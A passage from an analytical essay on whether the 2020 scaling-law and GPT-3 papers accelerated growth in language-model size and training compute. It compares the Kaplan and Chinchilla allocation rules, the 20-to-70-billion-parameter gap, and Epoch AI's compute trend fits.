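The existing trend toward larger models could even have been a reason to stop scaling. In 2020, skeptics of scale cited Turing-NLG's small improvement on Megatron-LM's LAMBADA score. Without GPT-3's much larger gain, other companies might have agreed with the skeptics.

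How much a developer increased model size at each step is one clue to whether it was following a trend or betting on scale. Megatron-LM was between five and six times the size of GPT-2, and Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM, so each team could see fairly soon whether the extra size had helped. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and OpenAI relied on a scaling curve to predict how it would perform. A developer's response to a poor result is another clue, because one that had bet on scale would be more likely to keep going.

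Companies' budget records could show whether GPT-3 changed their plans. If a company's managers rejected a model of GPT-3's size in 2019 but approved one in late 2020, GPT-3 probably changed their minds, especially if the company had enough chips all along. If they approved one before the GPT-3 paper came out, the existing trend toward larger models was enough to persuade them.

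## The case that the laws changed what was scaled more than how fast

A developer can build a larger model with the same compute by training it on less text. Some researchers think OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws persuaded developers to do this, and that developers changed course after DeepMind published a different law in 2022. If so, the growth in model size in 2020 and 2021 makes the race look faster than it was, and developers could have built better models with the same compute.

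### Two rules for dividing compute

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, C. In their experiments, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model about 5.4 times as large (10^0.73) and train it on about 1.9 times as many tokens (10^0.27). With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 155 times as large but trained on only about 6.5 times as many tokens.

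Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They reasoned that larger models learned more from each token and that the last stretch of training improved a model very little. They estimated that researchers usually trained a model until its loss was about 2% above the lowest it could reach. They calculated that a developer should instead use a model 2.7 times larger and stop when its loss was about 10% above its lowest, which would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

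Earlier work had instead suggested that data should grow at least as fast as model size. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that data should grow faster, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. In the formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2019, the two grow together.

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and tokens should both grow as about C^0.5, where C is compute. Rosenfeld and colleagues had reached nearly the same conclusion. Ten times the compute then means 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, and the ratio stays at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

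Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes on four different amounts of text each, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.50.
- They set nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss traced a valley, with the best size at the bottom. The exponent was 0.49.
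- They fitted a formula to all the final losses, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which has the same form as Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula. The exponent was 0.46.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) had described DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the new rule, the best model for Gopher's compute would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

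Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also slightly outscored Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA, 77.4% to 76.6%, with less than a seventh as many parameters.

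The fitted formula helps explain the result because it separates the loss added by having too few parameters from the loss added by having too little text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited text adds 0.22. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.09 and 0.14. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by less than its additional text lowers it, so the total falls from 1.97 to 1.92.

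The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla's training also used a slightly better method for adjusting the parameters, and its training text, more than four times as long, was more likely to contain test material. DeepMind had only this one pair of models at full scale. But the gains were large and appeared on many kinds of task, including some where leaked test material was less of a concern.

### Why the rules disagree

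Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had mishandled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every run. When they measured a model after a few billion tokens, the learning rate had barely started to fall, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a shorter schedule.

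Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They analyzed more than 900 training runs, starting with a close copy of the OpenAI setup and correcting one feature at a time. The table gives their results on a web-text dataset similar to OpenAI's.

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
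|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.86 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings to each model, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 |

The starting figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' published rule included a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments to its weights. Without that correction, their exponent was 0.88.

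The last layer of the network produced a probability for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the layer accounts for most of the compute in the smallest models.

The warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues made it last about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was longer than an entire well-planned run. Finishing the warmup meant training these models on extra text, so they seemed to need a lot of data. Larger models needed little more data than this, so it seemed that data should grow slowly with model size.

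*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team excluded the embedding, a table that converts each token into numbers the network can process. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 10 million other parameters has about 20 million in total, and a model with 1 billion others has about 1.05 billion. The second model is 100 times larger by the Kaplan team's count but only about 52 times larger by total parameters, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

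Pearce and Song then used DeepMind's loss formula to simulate models in OpenAI's size range. When they left out embedding parameters, as OpenAI had, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters.

The two explanations overlap, and in both the distortion comes from experimenting on small models. A rival that had secretly repeated the research on a similar budget could easily have made the same mistakes.

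DeepMind's rule has needed corrections too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and found problems with the formula fit, although their own fit brings the exponent closer to 0.5. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the exponent. Li and colleagues found a best ratio at large scale below 18 when they fitted a law only to models with 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they used only models with 22 or more.

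### Tokens per parameter

If developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the number of training tokens per parameter should have dropped after 2020 and kept falling as compute grew. The table shows this ratio for the large dense models of 2019 to 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues give the figures for AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 and the token count for Megatron-Turing NLG. The figures for Google's PaLM come from a later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

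| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 19 |
| T5 | 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 91 |
| Turing-NLG | 2020 | 17 billion | 157 billion | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
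| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters dropped sharply with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues wrote that, based on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". But they worked at OpenAI and didn't need the scaling laws to be published to use them, so whether publication mattered depends on the models that came after GPT-3.

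The ratio of training tokens to parameters had also started to fall before the scaling law could have had much influence. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on the same schedule as Megatron-LM, a model half its size, so Turing-NLG had half as many training tokens per parameter. Reusing a schedule for a larger model shifts compute toward parameters whether or not the developer consults a scaling law.

### Following the rule or copying GPT-3

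GPT-3's successors did not follow Kaplan and colleagues' rule very closely. The next table shows how the rule, starting from GPT-3, would have divided the compute of three later models between parameters and tokens. Each cell gives both numbers in billions.

| Model | Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | By the rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.6 | 247 / 341 | 280 / 300 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2.7 | 364 / 393 | 530 / 270 |
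| PaLM | 8.0 | 800 / 526 | 540 / 780 |

Gopher used more compute than GPT-3, and DeepMind put all of the extra into model size. Nvidia and Microsoft went further and trained Megatron-Turing NLG on fewer tokens than GPT-3. Google divided PaLM's extra compute almost evenly between size and data, which is closer to DeepMind's rule than to OpenAI's. GPT-3 itself was smaller than OpenAI's rule implied. For the compute GPT-3 used, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives roughly 300 billion to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size.

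The figures for Jurassic-1 and Gopher look more like imitation of GPT-3. DeepMind trained all six Gopher models on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI used for each model in the GPT-3 family, although the smallest Gopher model had only 44 million parameters. A developer following the rule would have trained the small models on far less text.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed both the scaling-law paper and GPT-3's training setup for the habit of training on about 300 billion tokens. Many of them had worked on Gopher, so for that model their explanation is close to a first-hand account. The two causes are hard to separate because OpenAI had used the law to plan GPT-3. A developer who copied GPT-3's token count was indirectly following the law, and could do so only because OpenAI had published the number.

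### Whether developers had a choice

A shortage of text didn't limit how much DeepMind used to train Gopher. It had already collected about 2.35 trillion tokens and used 12.8% of them. A year later it trained Chinchilla on the same collection, with a slightly different mix of sources. OpenAI also had more text than it used, with about 499 billion tokens in its filtered sources.

Nvidia and Microsoft had less text to spare. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* lists sources totaling about 339 billion tokens, and training went through two of those sources more than three times. But the companies could have collected more text if they had planned a longer run. They took only two monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because they wanted about 150 billion tokens from it. OpenAI had used 41 snapshots.

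Engineering mostly favored smaller models. Megatron-Turing NLG needed more than 10 terabytes of memory for its parameters and training state, and a single copy took up 280 GPUs. A model a quarter of the size would have been much easier to handle.

Larger models have the practical advantage of needing fewer training steps. Each step has to wait for the one before, so adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.2 times the ideal size needs 45% fewer steps and only 20% more compute. Chinchilla needed about nine times as many steps as Gopher because DeepMind trained it on more text in smaller batches. A company with many chips and a deadline could reasonably have chosen the larger model, but DeepMind managed the longer run when it had a reason to try.

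### After Chinchilla

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published in March 2022, provides a rough natural experiment. If developers respond to published laws, they should have started training models on more text per parameter after it came out. Google published PaLM only about a week later, so PaLM is not a fair test.

Later models changed in the predicted direction. Pearce and Song credit the Chinchilla paper with starting a trend toward "more modest model sizes being trained on more data". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts GPT-3 and Gopher, which were trained on one or two tokens per parameter, with later models that developers deliberately trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to Porian and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the team behind MiniCPM, a small model, repeated parts of DeepMind's analysis and derived their own rules.

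The reversal is good evidence that developers pay attention to published advice about dividing their compute, but weaker evidence that a scaling law can start a race. The Chinchilla paper showed developers how to get a better model for the same money, which any company would welcome. For the 2020 papers to have sped up the race, companies must have spent much more because of what they read. DeepMind also published the law with a model that beat larger ones, so developers may have responded more to the demonstration than to the formula.

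### The cost of serving a model

Smaller models take less compute to run, which gave developers another reason to prefer them. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. Running it therefore uses more compute in total than training did once it has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For Gopher, that would be after 900 billion tokens. Chinchilla takes a quarter as much compute per token, so a company with many users would prefer it even if the two models were equally good.

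Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in an appendix that a smaller model is useful when running costs matter. Those costs became pressing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued that demand probably far exceeded what companies had planned for.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (December 2024) estimated that the leading models had shrunk nearly tenfold since GPT-4. Erdil put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, its successor GPT-4o at about 200 billion, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. The companies had not published these sizes, so Erdil worked mainly from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also ran much faster. Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor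 of two.

The sizes of models with downloadable parameters were public. The best of these at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both were smaller than GPT-3 and scored higher overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

Erdil listed the switch to DeepMind's law and the cost of serving users among the causes of the shrinkage. A developer that switches from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's law builds a smaller model once, then makes its models larger again as compute grows. High serving costs, however, can keep models small even as compute grows, because the developer uses the extra compute to train on more text.

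Meta's models fit the second pattern. Meta used more compute for Llama 3 than for Llama 2 but kept a 70-billion-parameter version, although DeepMind's Chinchilla law would have implied a larger one. GPT-4 came out a year after the Chinchilla paper and was ten times the size of GPT-3, so the law did not make the leading models shrink immediately. The Chinchilla paper can plausibly explain why developers moved from one or two tokens per parameter to about 20, but serving costs better explain why many went far beyond that.

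Training also changed in other ways that favored small models. Developers could train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. They also began training models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which makes the cost of each token matter more. These pressures may not keep models small forever. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, expected in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave about a 60% chance that the leading models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years. Such forecasts are hard to check when companies keep model sizes secret.

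### Larger models and better models

The shift toward more parameters and relatively less text accounts for only part of the growth in model size. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG and used about 20 times the compute. If OpenAI had used Turing-NLG's nine tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model with about 75 billion parameters. Greater compute therefore explains a 4.4-fold increase in size, and training on relatively less text explains the remaining factor of 2.3. The same calculation for Megatron-Turing NLG, starting from GPT-3's ratio, gives about 290 billion parameters instead of the actual 530 billion.

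Those extra parameters wasted compute. By DeepMind's fitted formula, a developer who divided compute well between parameters and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a third of its compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the figure is about half. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a general formula for the compute a developer saves by switching from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's. The saving grows as compute increases, because OpenAI's rule moves further from the best ratio of parameters to data.

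The 2020 law may therefore have made models larger but worse than they could have been for the compute used. How much of that inefficiency came from publishing the law depends on how developers would otherwise have divided their compute between model size and training text. Some might have reused old training schedules, as Microsoft did for Turing-NLG, and still trained on too little text. The 2022 publication had the opposite effect, because it let any developer still training models like Gopher reach the same loss with a third to a half of the compute.

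## Whether growth in size and compute changed after 2020

Language models began to grow much faster in 2018, before OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3 papers. After 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models grew more slowly than before. Researchers reached both findings by fitting trend lines to data on published models, and the results vary considerably depending on which models they include.

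### Model size

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) uses the parameter counts of 238 AI systems from the 1950s to 2022. Each system had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a record score on a benchmark or a role in an important product. The dataset includes only the largest model from each paper. The paper measures growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Growth of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year increases model size by about a quarter annually, and growth of 0.9 multiplies it by about eight.

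| Models | Number of models | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| All, 2018 to 2022 | 129 | 0.9 | 4 months | 0.31 |
| Below 20 billion parameters, 2018 to 2022 | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| Above 70 billion parameters, 2018 to 2022 | 27 | 0 | none | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in size that the trend line accounts for, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

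The speed-up began in mid-2018, a year and a half before the scaling-law paper, so neither OpenAI paper can have caused it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an earlier count that put the break for language models between 2016 and 2018. But a trend line with a single break in 2018 can't show whether growth changed again in 2020, because the figure of 0.9 is an average over years before and after the papers.

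Among recent models, those with fewer than 20 billion parameters grew about threefold a year. GPT-3 was the first language model with more than 70 billion, and models above that size showed no growth over the next two years.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the flat trend. Villalobos and colleagues chose the dividing line after looking at the chart, and they warn that with so few models they may be fitting noise. Only 12 of the 27 were language models. Selecting models by size also flattens the trend, because a cutoff at 70 billion parameters removes more models from the early years, when most were smaller, so the average of the remaining models starts too high.

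Mixture-of-experts models also distort the trend in size. Google published two very large ones early in the period, GShard in 2020 and Switch in January 2021. Including them makes language models above 70 billion parameters seem to get smaller over time, when the trend is otherwise flat. Switch has more than a trillion parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that Google trained it with only about a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

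The market-research firm Omdia found a similar pattern over a longer period. It calculates that leading models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 but by about 5% a year since then, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). Several leading developers now keep their model sizes secret, so the later figure must be based partly on guesses.

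Before 2018, language models, image models and game-playing systems all grew at about the same slow rate. After that, language models grew fastest, image models grew at a moderate pace and game-playing systems fell behind. Language models still led when models above 70 billion parameters were excluded. A lead like this would be expected if publication drove the growth, but it began in 2018, which fits the arrival of the transformer better than it fits anything OpenAI published in 2020.

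### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

In the two years after GPT-3, developers published many language models below 20 billion parameters and a good number above 70 billion, but hardly any in between. Derek Jones first pointed out this gap, and Villalobos and colleagues investigated it. The gap initially lay between Turing-NLG (17 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion). Google's FLAN (137 billion) and DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion) later narrowed it from above, and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model narrowed it from below.

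Anthropic, Google and Naver all had models in this range. Anthropic's, with 52 billion parameters, did not meet the criteria for the dataset, and Google's and Naver's were smaller versions of larger models. It is unclear why almost nobody made a model of this size their main result.

Villalobos and colleagues tested whether chance could have produced the gap by simulating 238 models with the same publication dates as the real ones. They assumed that model size followed a steady exponential trend with random scatter, both fitted to the real data, and measured the widest gap in size between any two groups of at least ten models. After repeating the simulation 10,000 times, they estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000. The probability was 2% for language models alone and 23% for a mixed category that includes speech and drawing systems, so the gap in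 the mixed category could easily be chance.

The 2% probability matters most here, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers tested the gap after noticing it, which makes a striking result more likely. The simulation also assumed a constant growth rate, although the same paper shows that growth sped up in 2018. The low probability may therefore be evidence against that assumption as much as against the gap arising by chance.

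Villalobos and colleagues considered several causes. The main technical one is the difficulty of splitting a model across machines. A single machine, with 8 or 16 GPUs joined by fast connections, could train a model with about 20 billion parameters. A larger model had to run on several machines with slower connections between them, and the team had to rework its software. Because the team only had to do this once, going from 40 to 60 billion parameters could cost less than going from 20 to 40 billion, so it made sense to go well past the threshold. The researchers were confident that the threshold exists but doubted that it mattered much, because the developers they corresponded with had not named it as a major factor in their decisions.

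Running a finished model has a similar threshold. One GPU could run a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion, which EleutherAI gave as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta also wanted to widen access to large models, but it released OPT-175B, which runs on 16 GPUs.

The researchers largely rejected two other explanations for the gap. Jones had suggested that above 50 billion parameters, using a specially built supercomputer becomes cheaper than renting ordinary cloud machines, but most developers on both sides of the gap used chips that anyone could rent. Differences in wealth don't explain the gap either, because Google, Microsoft and DeepMind built many small models as well as big ones, yet published almost nothing in the middle.

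The remaining explanation was the incentive to beat GPT-3. A developer that wanted the best language model in 2021 had to build one at least as large as GPT-3 or find a better method, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. A model with 40 billion parameters would have been expensive and probably would have performed worse than GPT-3. The list of models fits this explanation. Of the 14 models above the gap that Villalobos and colleagues describe, ten were notable for record results in generating text in English, Chinese or Korean. Most of those below the gap had other purposes, such as testing a new training method or handling Arabic. The researchers based these descriptions on quick readings of the papers' abstracts.

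They called this the best-supported explanation but were not confident that it accounts for the whole gap. A big jump in size does not always leave a gap behind it. Word2Vec, a language system from 2013, was also about ten times larger than anything before it, and no gap followed. They suggested that 2020 may have been different because the jump was expensive and because scaling laws had become important.

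How much publication mattered depends heavily on which explanation is right. Any developer going beyond 20 billion parameters had to split its model across machines, whatever OpenAI published. Competing for the record, however, required knowing what size and scores to beat, and the GPT-3 paper reported both. If this competition explains most of the gap, the paper led some developers to build models with well over 100 billion parameters when they might otherwise have stopped at 30 or 40 billion.

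A contest to build the largest model raises model sizes once but doesn't make them keep growing faster, because a rival needs to beat the record only slightly. AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters, three billion more than GPT-3. The contest can also leave fewer developers competing. Villalobos and colleagues predict that a sudden jump in model size by one rich developer will lead poorer groups to work on other problems and rich competitors to spend more.

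### The AlphaGo problem

Compute is a better measure of total effort than size is, but the compute trend depends heavily on two game-playing systems from 2017.

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that this growth had stalled as soon as OpenAI described it. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of his argument, the largest run of 2020, which trained GPT-3, took only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest run of 2017, which trained DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. At the pace OpenAI had reported, the 2020 run would have taken about 500 times as much.

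Sevilla and colleagues tried to explain the stall with a dataset of 123 systems. They argued that a separate trend began in late 2015, when a few large companies started building systems that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time. Across 19 of these large systems from between 2016 and early 2022, compute doubled about every 11 months, compared with about every six months for ordinary systems. Because the large systems were so few, the 95% interval for their doubling time runs from 8 to 26 months, and the researchers say the slower growth could be noise.

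The researchers first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then found a numerical cutoff that matched their selection. Moving the cutoff made little difference. A looser one that admitted 32 systems instead of 20 lengthened the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero made more difference when Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems that set a new compute record. With the two included, they describe the doubling time as about a year, although their table gives 8.5 months. Without them, it was 7.5 months, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.93. The two systems used so much more compute than others of their time that they kept several later systems from setting records.

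Epoch AI has since revised the AlphaGo figures. Its current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would mean GPT-3 took nearly 480 times as much compute, not 1.5 times. The revision may reflect a different view of what counts as training. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and generating those games used most of its compute.

The stall looks different with the new figures. The table below uses Epoch AI's estimates to list each model that set a compute record among language models from 2016 to April 2022.

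| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Google | September 2016 | 0.7 × 10²² | – |
| RoBERTa-Large | Facebook | July 2019 | 0.9 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| Megatron-BERT | Nvidia | September 2019 | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 11 × 10²² | 3.3 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 31 × 10²² | 2.8 |
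| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 37 × 10²² | 1.2 |
| FLAN | Google | September 2021 | 200 × 10²² | 5.4 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 250 × 10²² | 1.3 |

Compute for the largest language models barely rose for almost three years, then increased 13-fold between July 2019 and January 2020. That increase ended with Meena, a chatbot Google published five days after the scaling-law paper and before GPT-3, so neither publication caused it. GPT-3 then used 2.8 times as much compute as Meena, a record that stood for more than 14 months.

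GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the next-largest dense model, Turing-NLG, but used less than three times as much training compute as the previous record holder, Meena. Meena was much smaller than Turing-NLG, but Google trained it with about seven times as much compute. The 2020 jump was therefore much larger in parameters than in compute, which fits the view that developers were shifting toward larger parameter counts.

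These compute estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, treats even "confident" figures as accurate only to within a factor of three in either direction, which is about the difference in training compute between Meena and GPT-3. The guide counts only the active experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so models like Switch don't inflate the compute trend the way they inflate the parameter trend.

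### The ten largest language models

A trend through record holders depends on a handful of models. In 2024, Epoch AI instead used every language model that ranked among the ten largest by compute when it came out. The series ran from June 2017, when Google published the transformer, to May 2024. A single trend line through the whole period rises about tenfold a year, but a line with one bend fits better. The best fit puts the bend at June 2020, after which compute grew about fivefold a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3).

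The tenfold figure is an average that includes the slower years after 2020, so growth before the slowdown must have been faster. This is partly because the series starts at a low level of compute. Google trained its first transformer with about 1/900 of the compute it had used less than a year earlier for GNMT, its translation system. Transformers could therefore grow very quickly for a while just by returning to a scale that Google had already reached.

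The date of the bend is uncertain, with a 90% interval from April 2019 to December 2021. That period includes Megatron-LM, both OpenAI papers, Nvidia's A100 chip and the announcement of Gopher. Even if the June 2020 estimate is exactly right, the bend came only a few days after the GPT-3 paper, too soon for rivals to have planned and trained a large model in response.

Epoch AI also tried a line with a break at one date, where compute can jump to a new level and then grow at a new rate. It compared the three lines using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity. Lower scores are better. The straight line scored 151.2, the bent line 136.3 and the line with a jump 135.7. Something probably changed around 2020, but the last two scores are too close to distinguish a plain slowdown from a jump followed by a new growth rate. In the line with a jump,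 compute grows by a factor of 6.7 a year after the break, with an interval of 3.5 to 9.3.

### What the slowdown rules out

On either fit, the largest language models did not start growing faster after 2020. This is strong evidence against the claim that publishing scaling laws and GPT-3 raised the annual growth rate of compute.

Steady growth after 2020 would be evidence against faster growth, but much weaker evidence that large models didn't arrive earlier. An earlier arrival would show up as a single jump, whatever the growth rate afterwards. The compute trend before 2020 can help to estimate how much sooner large models arrived.

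GPT-3 itself doesn't count as an effect of publication, because OpenAI trained it beforehand, so the evidence is what other developers did next. In Epoch AI's current table, ten language models from other developers exceeded GPT-3's compute between August 2021 and early April 2022. AlphaGo Zero remained an outlier for much longer. By the older estimates, it also used far more compute than other systems of its time, and almost nobody matched it for years after DeepMind published it in *Nature*. A very large system doesn't automatically lead others to build equally large ones, so something about GPT-3 or its timing was different. A language model has many more commercial uses than a Go program, which may be enough to explain the difference.

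Growth might also have slowed even more without publication. Epoch AI suggests that transformers grew so fast before 2020 because they were catching up with the largest AI systems of any kind. Once they had caught up, their developers faced the same limits on chips and money as everyone else. Excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, compute for the ten largest systems across all fields grew only about 4.2 times a year after 2018. Language models could hardly have kept growing tenfold a year after catching up.

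The papers could have sped up growth in language-model compute even if that growth slowed in 2020. Suppose, as an invented example, that annual growth fell from tenfold to fivefold, but would have fallen to threefold without the papers. After four years, compute would be 625 times its starting level instead of 81 times, so publication would have raised it almost eightfold.

The revised AlphaGo figures change when language models caught up, but not by enough to support the tenfold trend. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* says that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Master were the first to pass 10²³ FLOP, and that language models took two years to follow. In the current table, the first to pass was AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, in October 2019, and the language model Meena followed three months later. Under both sets of figures, language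 models had caught up by the time GPT-3 came out.

Other factors held developers back in the same years. Sevilla and colleagues list a worldwide chip shortage from 2020 to 2022, during which graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. They also mention the engineering difficulty of very large training runs, limited budgets, and companies that trained large models without announcing them. If publication pushed growth up while shortages pushed it down, the trend line shows only their combined effect.

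### Wider samples and later years

The slowdown appears only among the largest models. Epoch AI found that compute for all notable AI systems grew by a factor of 3.2 a year from 2010 to June 2020 and 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, so growth must have been faster after June 2020. For the ten largest systems of any kind, compute grew by a factor of 6.9 a year over the first period and 5.3 a year over the second.

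The rise could mean that many more developers began building fairly large models, which would support the view that publication sped up the race. It could also reflect a change in which systems became notable. Language models need a lot of compute, so if they made up a growing share of notable systems, the average would rise even if no field had sped up. Epoch AI found no firm evidence of a break in the overall trend for notable systems, but could not rule out an acceleration.

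Google had the money and staff to respond to GPT-3 at once, so its models are a useful test of whether growth sped up. Compute for the largest models from Google and DeepMind grew about 4.9 times a year between 2012 and 2024. Epoch AI checked whether Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, marked an acceleration and found no decisive sign of one. When Epoch AI allowed for a break in the Google and DeepMind trend, the best-fitting date was January 2018, before GPT-3. Google may still have changed direction after GPT-3, for example by moving compute from games and images to language, which a company-wide total would not show.

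Epoch AI also checked what trends up to June 2020 would have predicted. They suggested that the training compute of the largest models would grow three- to sevenfold a year. Starting from GPT-3, that range implies a largest model of roughly 0.7 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a forecast that ignored any effects of publication would have been about right. But the forecast starts from GPT-3's own compute, so it tests only the growth after GPT-3 and can't show whether compute jumped in 2020.

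Training compute has continued to grow at about the same pace since 2020. In *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, or a little over fourfold growth a year between the two models.

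Growth after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence about the effect of the 2020 papers, because by then companies had revenue and investors to pay for larger runs and had found new uses for compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because additional training after the main run was giving better returns. If the 2020 papers changed the growth rate, the change should be clearest in 2021 and 2022, but there are few models from those years to measure it with.

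The three main studies of these trends aren't independent of one another, because they share several researchers and use successive versions of the same data. Small changes in the sample can also make the estimates too imprecise to be useful. When Epoch AI fitted a bent line to all notable language models since 2017, instead of the ten largest at each date, the best-fitting bend moved to September 2019. The 90% interval for annual growth after that date ran from 1.5 times to more than 11,000 times.

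## What the models cited as evidence show

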